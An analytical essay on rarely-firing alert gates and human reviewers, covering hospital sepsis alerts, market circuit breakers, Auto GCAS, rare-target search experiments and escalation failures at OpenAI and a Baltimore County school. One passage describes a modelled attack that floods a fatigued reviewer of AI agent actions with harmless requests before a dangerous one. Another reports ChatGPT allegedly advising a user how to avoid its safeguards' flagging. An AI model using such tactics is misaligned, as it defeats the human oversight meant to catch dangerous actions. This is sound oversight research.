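SCREEN began by logging alerts without showing them to staff. Once staff could see the alerts, they were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours. However, the same rule fired for 14.6% of patients when staff could see the alerts and 17.6% when they couldn't. A patient's first alert comes before any response to it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trial ran through the first waves of Covid-19, when the mix of patients was changing. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* also criticises the published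 paper for neglecting the absolute difference in deaths and for not making clear in its conclusion that it counted only deaths in hospital.

At RWJBarnabas, the share of high-risk stays with a call to the rapid-response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, or about 12 extra calls per 100 stays. The adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, or roughly three fewer deaths per 100 stays. If the extra calls accounted for the whole drop, about one in four must have saved a life. This seems too high, although the alerts may also have led staff to make some calls earlier than they otherwise would have. The researchers credit a combination of training, greater awareness and automatic notifications.

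This before-and-after comparison has no control group of hospitals without the system. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an earlier evaluation in which deaths fell significantly among patients who triggered alerts, but also among those who didn't. Something other than the alerts was probably helping both groups. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) reports a similar problem in the records of 718,000 patients in the UK's National Health Service. The odds of death fell at every hospital group studied, but after adjustment for existing trends, the fall was significant at only two of the three that had introduced sepsis screening.

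Another way to find a comparison group is to compare patients who score just above and just below the alert threshold. They should be almost equally ill, but only those above it set off an alert. Researchers at one US hospital used this method, called regression discontinuity, on 9,938 patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the alert reduced a combined outcome of team calls, intensive-care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. This design controls well for differences between patients, but it measures the effect only near the threshold. The outcome is also awkward because a call to the team counts as a bad event, whereas at RWJBarnabas the extra calls were the intended benefit.

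A comparison of outcomes is much weaker when patients are grouped by whether staff responded. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), within 24 hours staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 patients with alerts. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of this group and 2.07% of the rest, or about 15 and 31 patients. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded could have been counted in the second group, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

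*The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026), a review of ward monitors that raise alerts, found better survival in five studies and no significant change in seven. A score can probably save lives when it alerts staff who have time to respond. The size of the benefit probably depends more on those staff than on the score, but none of these studies separates their effects.

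### Market-wide trading halts

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day (MarketBeat, 2020). The 15-minute halts give traders time to check information and reconsider their orders, but nobody has to approve the next trade.

The industry adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), they occurred only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997, and then four times in March 2020, as markets reacted to Covid-19. That is five halts in just over thirty years, but the last four came from one crisis, so they provide much less evidence than four separate crashes would.

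A market-wide halt also leaves no unaffected US shares for comparison, so researchers have to compare the minutes around a halt with other times or other markets. They don't fully agree about what happened in March 2020. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, finds that after trading resumed, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and trading costs fell. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but that investors bought more of the worst-hit shares. Both could be right if trading was expensive in the first minutes and became cheaper later.

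The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy quotes the New York Stock Exchange as saying that on three of the four days with halts, prices settled near the 7% trigger for most of the rest of the day. On 16 March, they later fell almost twice as far. Nobody knows where prices would have settled without a halt.

### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the claim that traders rush to sell as a threshold approaches because they fear that a halt will trap them. Suppose a trader plans to sell this afternoon. Let *q* be the probability that a halt comes first, *K* the cost of being unable to sell during it, and *d* the extra cost of selling now. The trader sells now if

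*qK* > *d*.

Each early sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises *q* for everyone else and prompts more sales. A halt rule meant to calm the market could then cause the price fall that triggers a halt.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its scheme stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The index crossed both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, the market lost more than 10% of its value, and regulators suspended the scheme on 8 January. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so both *q* and *K* were high. In the US, the market has to fall another six points after the first halt to trigger a second, which also lasts only 15 minutes. Still, a market that was going to crash anyway would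 also have crossed both Chinese thresholds quickly.

The US evidence is mixed on whether traders rush to trade as a halt approaches. The MIT centre observed that prices appeared to accelerate towards the 7% threshold in March 2020. But its sample includes only days when the market reached the threshold, so prices were bound to be falling just before it. A fair test would also include days when the market fell 6% and recovered, and similar falls in markets without a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges paper found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts.

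If traders hold back because a halt is near, the gate is changing behaviour below its threshold, just as it would if they rushed to sell. Either response would break the rule that a reserve gate does not affect ordinary outputs, even if the gate never fired.

At the payments firm, honest customers who know about holds might split a house deposit into several transfers to avoid one. A log of the gate's firings wouldn't record this. A secret shadow gate wouldn't reveal it either, because customers can't react to a gate they don't know about. To detect it, the firm would have to compare the sizes and timing of ordinary payments before and after it announced the gate.

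### An aircraft that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies a fighter jet away from the ground when it predicts a crash. It takes control from the pilot, who may be unconscious, instead of calling a person. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. The parts of its history that are useful for reserve gates are its rule against interfering with normal flight and the way the Air Force counts its successes.

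Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, requires the automatic ground collision avoidance system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding unnecessary warnings above recovering the aircraft. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot. The system therefore intervenes only when a collision is imminent, and it disables itself if its sensor data is unreliable.

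The rule makes sense if the number of crashes prevented is roughly proportional to *ru*, where *r* is the system's sensitivity and *u* is the share of flying time during which pilots leave it on. A system that catches 98% of impending crashes but is on for only 60% of flying time prevents about 59% of them. One that catches 90% and is on for 95% of the time prevents about 86%. The cost rule for setting a threshold doesn't account for people switching the system off, so a firm whose staff might switch off an annoying gate has a reason to set its threshold higher than that rule suggests.

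Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by the system have risen over time. Defence Blog reported nine aircraft and ten pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

Calling an activation a "save" requires showing that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and flight data can show this fairly convincingly. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a video from the cockpit display of the fourth confirmed save. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (AviationSafetyX Wiki) reports that the pilot passed out in an 8.1g turn at about 17,000 feet and the jet dived under full power for twenty seconds. The system took over at 8,760 feet, when the jet was travelling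 at 652 knots and pointing almost 55 degrees below the horizon.

At that speed and angle, the jet was losing about 270 metres of height a second and would have reached sea level in under ten seconds. The ground was probably above sea level, and the jet also needed height to pull out of the dive, so without help the pilot would have had to wake and react within a few seconds to survive.

Other activations are harder to judge. A pilot who was awake and flying low may insist that the pull-up was unnecessary, while an engineer may think the pilot misjudged the height, so one will record a false trigger and the other a save. The design team tried to settle such questions in advance by developing criteria for a nuisance activation with a recovery system that pilots activate themselves. Whether an activation is a nuisance also depends on the aircraft and where it flies. In an evaluation of a version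 for small civil aircraft, over 30% of flights included an unnecessary activation, especially around airports.

A count of saves alone doesn't give the miss rate. The research laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Twelve saves couldn't establish this even without a miss, because the true rate could still be as low as 78% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). Showing a rate of at least 98% from operational records would take about 149 demands without a miss, so any support must come mostly from tests, simulations or reconstructions of earlier crashes.

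### Pooling demands and reconstructing rescues

Kaiser Permanente could measure a difference in deaths because it pooled thousands of demands, even though nobody could say which patients the system had saved. The Air Force has few demands, but it can reconstruct each dive and use speed and height to calculate where the aircraft would have gone. Researchers who study market halts have few crises to pool and cannot calculate where prices would have gone without the halt.

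The payments firm is closer to the Air Force, because after a hold the officer can ask the customer about the payment, which usually reveals whether the gate stopped a theft or delayed an honest payment. Stopping a theft doesn't prove that the gate saved the money, because the receiving bank might have returned it. Pooling records across firms would also help. A hundred firms of the same size would together have about 365 hijacked payments a year, while a single firm has three or four. The firms would need a common definition of theft, and differences between them would limit what they could learn, as differences between hospitals did in MERIT. Switching on the gates at different times and comparing each firm's records before and after would reduce that problem.

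The fields also differ in how easily they can find misses. Hospitals record deaths and transfers whether or not an alert fired, so Kaiser Permanente knows that its monitor catches only 49% of deteriorations. When Auto GCAS misses, there is a crash to investigate. The payments firm will hear from most customers who lose money. For market halts, there is no agreed way to identify a day when trading should have stopped but didn't, so their miss rate is undefined.

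## Experiments on people who are called rarely

The cost rule for thresholds assumed that the payments firm's officers stop 80% of the thefts they review. If they released every payment the gate held, the gate would only cause delays. Experiments suggest that reviewers' accuracy depends partly on how many of the cases they see are genuine, so moving the threshold may also change how well the officers perform.

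### Missing what is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

For the payments officer, the relevant figure is the share of alarms that are genuine. This was 47% at a false-positive rate of one in a million, close to Wolfe's easier condition, and 0.9% at one in 10,000, close to the harder one. If officers missed thefts as often as the volunteers missed tools, the gate with the lower threshold, which catches 90% of thefts, would stop 63% of them, while the gate that catches 50% would stop about 47%. The lower threshold's lead would shrink from 40 percentage points to about 16. The real effect could be much smaller, because telephoning a customer is very different from looking for a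 hammer in a picture.

Detection gets worse still when targets are extremely rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about inspecting luggage. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. However, players lose little by missing a bomb in a game, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise.

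Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports this effect in trained staff. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a field test at a Boston hospital, where researchers slipped 50 mammogram cases with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' normal work, at one or two a week. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that the radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

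*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

### Haste, wandering minds and expectations

Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among other objects and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

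| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants had got so used to answering "absent" that they sometimes did so just before realising that they had seen a tool. In later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, a harder task, allowing corrections reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The payments firm could easily allow for such slips by waiting a few minutes after the officer clicks "release" before sending the money.

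Boredom may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, the target's rarity explained little beyond that.

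But Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering explains everything, since some of their models fitted almost equally well. They also relied on people's own reports, and researchers can't randomly assign mind wandering. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* gives another reason for caution. When people look for two targets at once, they miss the rarer one more often, although boredom and haste should affect both.

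Rarity can also have the opposite effect, because people may widen their idea of what counts as a target when clear examples become scarce. An officer who rarely sees a theft might start refusing slightly odd but honest payments. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines how feedback affects which of the two effects occurs.

### Alerts that staff override

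Clinicians usually override hospital software's warnings about possible prescription problems. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites research in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit and lead clinicians to overlook genuine alerts.

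A high override rate doesn't show how many important alerts clinicians overlook. The 2025 review describes a medical centre that produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Suppose 8 in every 100 alerts matter, and clinicians override 87 and accept 13. The 13 could include all eight important alerts or none. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) likewise warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, because the clinician may have a good reason to ignore the alert.

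Records of a more narrowly targeted alert support this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had been prescribed such a drug before, and about 4% otherwise. Most overrides therefore seem to reflect something the clinician knew about the patient, though a previous prescription doesn't prove that the next one is safe. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue.

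Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists one meant for emergency-department staff that fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Another, about suicidal thoughts, relied on old diagnoses and gave nurses no action to take. More staff training wouldn't fix either alert.

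Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts matters too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Nurses on busier wards may both receive more alerts and be more tired, so the study can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

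### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Reviewers can also fail by agreeing with the machine when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not come close to eliminating it.

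People may also stop looking for problems the machine hasn't flagged. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the critical events, while those with one responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag. A reserve gate could have the same effect on the firm's other staff, who may assume a payment is safe because the gate let it through.

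Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. For a time, a software fault produced some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

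These staff had information from the caller and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't make sense. They also made such decisions every day. The payments officer can get independent information by phoning the customer, but will have very little practice if the threshold is high. The Allegheny results are therefore less encouraging for a reserve gate than for a working gate.

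### Too many calls or too few

At a false-positive rate of one in 700, the officer gets about 14 calls a day, nearly all of them false. At one in a million, with 50% sensitivity, the officer gets five or six calls a year. Any gate that escalates creates this dilemma, because frequent calls may tire reviewers and get them into the habit of clicking "release", while rare calls leave them out of practice.

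Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied what pilots forget when automation does most of the flying by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. An officer might similarly remember how to use the case-management tool but forget which questions to ask to expose a thief.

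*Oversight Has a Capacity* explores the danger of too many calls, using its 125 labelled agent actions. The labels come from one person, and the paper tests how contestable they are by asking three reviewers to label the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. The formula is

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is how often pairs of reviewers agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all cases get the same label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with two graders, in which 90% agreement sounds impressive but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only about 0.44.

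A kappa of 0.52 usually counts as moderate agreement. However, the three reviewers were language models told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer, so some of the disagreement comes from their instructions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the models did.

In the paper's simulation of a tiring reviewer, the probability of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

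*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, reliability starts at 100%, begins to fall after the 25th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
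|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, more escalation makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one. With *C* at 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. If the guard escalates 26% of routine actions, the chance of success starts to rise only after about 100 harmless requests.

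These fatigue results come from a model rather than from observation. The model also omits the loss of skill when people review too little, and accounting for it would favour more escalation. Even the model's safest settings escalate about two-thirds of actions, so they offer little guidance for a reserve gate.

The paper calls for a human study to measure *r*(ℓ), and nobody seems to have published one for people who review AI agents' actions. The study of nurses is closer to the problem than the simulation, but it relies partly on the nurses' own reports of their vigilance. A firm with enough cases with known answers could measure the curve itself by recording how accuracy changes over a shift.

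### Planted cases and drills

Planting test cases among real ones can supply those answers and may also improve detection. In airport baggage screening, a system called Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. It tells screeners when the threat they have found is fictitious, and screeners who do badly over a month get more training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets in four experiments. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Planting 50 extra targets with feedback among 250 ordinary displays made the students better at finding the ordinary targets. Grouping the extra displays in the middle of the session, with a target in half of them, worked about as well.

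The other experiments used two targets, a T and an O. In one with 160 students, detection improved most for a target that made up all the planted cases and did not improve for one that the researchers never planted. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, largely because people looked first at shapes that resembled the more commonly planted target. In the last experiment, with 81 students, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Planted cases helped even without feedback, although feedback seemed to help with the target that was planted less often.

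The payments firm should therefore plant many kinds of theft, since practice with stolen passwords may not help officers recognise cloned voices. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% of alarms at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the firm would need to plant about 120 thefts a year. Reviewing them at €50 each would cost about €6,000. If they raised detection by 5.7 percentage points, as in the last experiment, they would save about €19,000 a year. That saving depends on students' gains in a letter search carrying over to payments, which nobody has shown.

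Evidence from working screeners is encouraging but limited. Airports that adopted Threat Image Projection detected more threats than those that didn't, according to earlier research that Becker and colleagues cite, but the airports may have differed in other ways and the performance data are classified. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained screeners spotted more threats during a burst of frequent ones, and that the improvement lasted into the next set of bags, where threats were rare again. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, such bursts were the only one of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments to improve detection, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but false alarms were so rare in their simple task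 that it may not have been a good test.

Planted cases are useful for measuring performance even if they don't improve it. If officers catch 80 of 100 planted thefts, the firm knows their detection rate for thefts of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. With three or four real thefts a year, it would need decades to learn as much. Officers must still treat every alarm as real, because someone who assumes an obvious theft is a test may respond too slowly.

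A drill tests more of the response, including whether the officer answers the telephone and has the authority to refuse the payment. But people can learn to pass the drill without learning to handle a real theft. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had been in training, but less appropriately and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The firm should vary the timing of drills and the kind of theft they simulate, and run some without warning.

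### Rotation, second readers and deciding first

Rotation addresses fatigue within a shift. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour. Regular changes of duty might therefore help an officer who handles alarms all day, but they won't help one who gets five or six a year. Sharing those few calls among four officers would also reduce each officer's practice to one or two calls a year, so a small team with regular planted cases may be better than a large rota.

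A second reader could help much more if the two people make independent mistakes. If each misses 30% of thefts, they would then both miss only 9% of thefts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 19.5%, by the formula for shared mistakes between a model and its trigger. The experiments that Becker and colleagues review had mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the effect of rarity. The second reader should at least decide without seeing the first one's answer, and the firm needs a rule for disagreements, such as holding the payment until both have spoken to the customer.

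Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's reduces deference, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The procedure could therefore be worthwhile where deference is the main problem, but not where the machine is usually right.

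Hiding the score from the payments officer wouldn't completely hide the machine's assessment, because the officer would still know that the gate had held the payment. The firm could weaken that hint by also sending the officer some randomly chosen payments without revealing which ones the gate had held. Those payments would give the officer more practice and might reveal thefts that the gate had missed, but they would take up the officer's time and make thefts a smaller share of the cases.

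## Case reports: a threshold not met, a cancellation not heeded, a backup not ready

Experiments usually test reviewers apart from the rest of the gate, but an investigation of a real failure can follow a case from the trigger to the final action and show where the process failed. At OpenAI, the trigger fired, but staff decided the case didn't meet the company's standard for calling the police. In Baltimore County, reviewers correctly cancelled a false alarm, but a school principal who hadn't seen the cancellation reported it anyway. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car relied on a human backup who wasn't watching the road.

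### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated detection flagged a ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed it and banned the user for misusing OpenAI's models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Some employees urged OpenAI to tell the police, but it did not, as the Wall Street Journal first reported and Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) recounts. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026) writes that the company had concluded the activity didn't meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at home and six at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

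OpenAI has one threshold for staff to review an account and a higher one for notifying the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the steps between them. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and may ban the user. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, they refer the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. In June 2025 the account crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, so the dispute is about where to set the higher one.

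The attack came about eight months after the ban, so it may have been accurate to say in June that no attack was imminent, even if the danger was credible. Requiring a threat to be both credible and imminent rules out early warnings, which give the police the most time to act but are the hardest to distinguish from fantasy.

The ban closed one account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second, which OpenAI says it found only after she had been identified as the shooter. Mother Jones reports that she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026. Some of these conversations took place after the ban, presumably on the second account. Lowering the threshold for calling the police has no effect on an account that nobody reviews.

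The chatbot may also have weakened its own oversight by helping a user evade the trigger for escalation. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that an earlier Mother Jones article described ChatGPT advising Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards without being flagged.

### The same words, a different threshold

On 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter quoted by The Logic that the company's new protocol would lead it to refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. BetaKit reports that OpenAI had spent several months refining its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The criteria now take more account of the possibility that users won't mention a target, a means or a time.

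The April post still gives the standard as an "imminent and credible risk", but the company changed what counts as evidence of one, and that was enough to reverse its decision on this account. Outsiders therefore learn little about where a threshold lies from its published wording. They would learn more from worked examples, such as anonymised conversations just above and just below it.

Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised for not alerting the police. In response to the letter, Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the changes. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The scrutiny began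 with OpenAI, and in late February Canadian ministers had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their escalation rules, though they intended to.

Outsiders still can't check whether the June 2025 messages met the standard that applied at the time. Weichel reported in September that British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California and that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Mother Jones obtained some of the later conversations, but those don't show what the reviewers saw in June.

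### Two hundred referrals without a baseline

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't break the referrals down by country or type of threat, or say how many led to arrests. Readers therefore can't tell from the total whether the new criteria increased referrals, or how many were justified.

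OpenAI claims that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports in support. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation.

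Based on these dates, his detention began about 20 June. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so it can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The case shows that a referral from a chatbot company in one country can lead to an arrest in another, but it doesn't establish that he would have attacked anyone.

OpenAI reports suspected child exploitation roughly 300 times as often as it makes police referrals for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation material in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. An illegal image is often evidence in itself, whereas a violent message requires a judgement about what the writer intends.

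OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Readers could use the report to judge the threshold only if it included the number of accounts staff reviewed, the number they referred, and what the police found.

### Whether the bar was too high

One known miss can't show that the threshold was wrong, because a lower bar would also have caught accounts whose users never hurt anyone. Let *N* be the number of accounts that a lower bar would refer for each one whose user goes on to kill eight people, and let *a* be the probability that a referral prevents the attack. The number of referrals for each death prevented is then

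*N* / (8*a*).

The values of *N* and *a* below are invented:

| Referrals for each such attacker (*N*) | Referrals per death prevented if *a* is 10% | Referrals per death prevented if *a* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 |

In the top row, a lower bar looks clearly worthwhile, even if many of the police visits are distressing. In the bottom row, the police would make tens of thousands of visits for each life saved, and some of those visits might end in injury or death. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row is closest to the truth. The rarity of mass shootings raises *N*, but reviewers had already judged this account bad enough to ban, which lowers it.

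The value of *a* is also uncertain. Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. A report from OpenAI might have added little to their file, or it might have prompted them to look for weapons.

The argument for a lower threshold follows from weighing missed threats against false alarms, since a school shooting is far worse than a needless police visit. OpenAI's staff also could do little else after the ban. They couldn't visit the user, speak to the family or search for weapons, while the police could at least try.

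But people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports several objections. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, warns that biased tools could flag minority groups more often. She also contrasts AI companies with therapists, who are licensed, trained to assess threats and bound by strict legal standards. People who fear a police visit may also stop talking to chatbots about their mental health, including some who would have benefited. Geist warns that making companies liable for reporting private conversations creates its own risks.

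Barez suggests looking for patterns across many sessions rather than relying on single statements. This could improve accuracy without changing the threshold, though the company would have to keep and study more of what people write. Another option is an independent body that assesses threats before the police get involved. OpenAI could start by sending it the accounts on which its own staff disagree, as they did in June 2025. There would probably be far fewer of these than accounts banned for violence, and people with more relevant training would give the borderline cases a second review.

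### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a false alarm led armed police to confront a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district uses Omnilert, software that searches school camera images for guns, and it had flagged the student when he was holding a bag of crisps. He recalled about eight police cars arriving and officers pointing guns at him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

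Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
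| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the district's rules, trained staff in its central safety office decide whether an alert is real, and only they notify the police. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only for their information. In this case, the staff assessed the alert correctly within two minutes.

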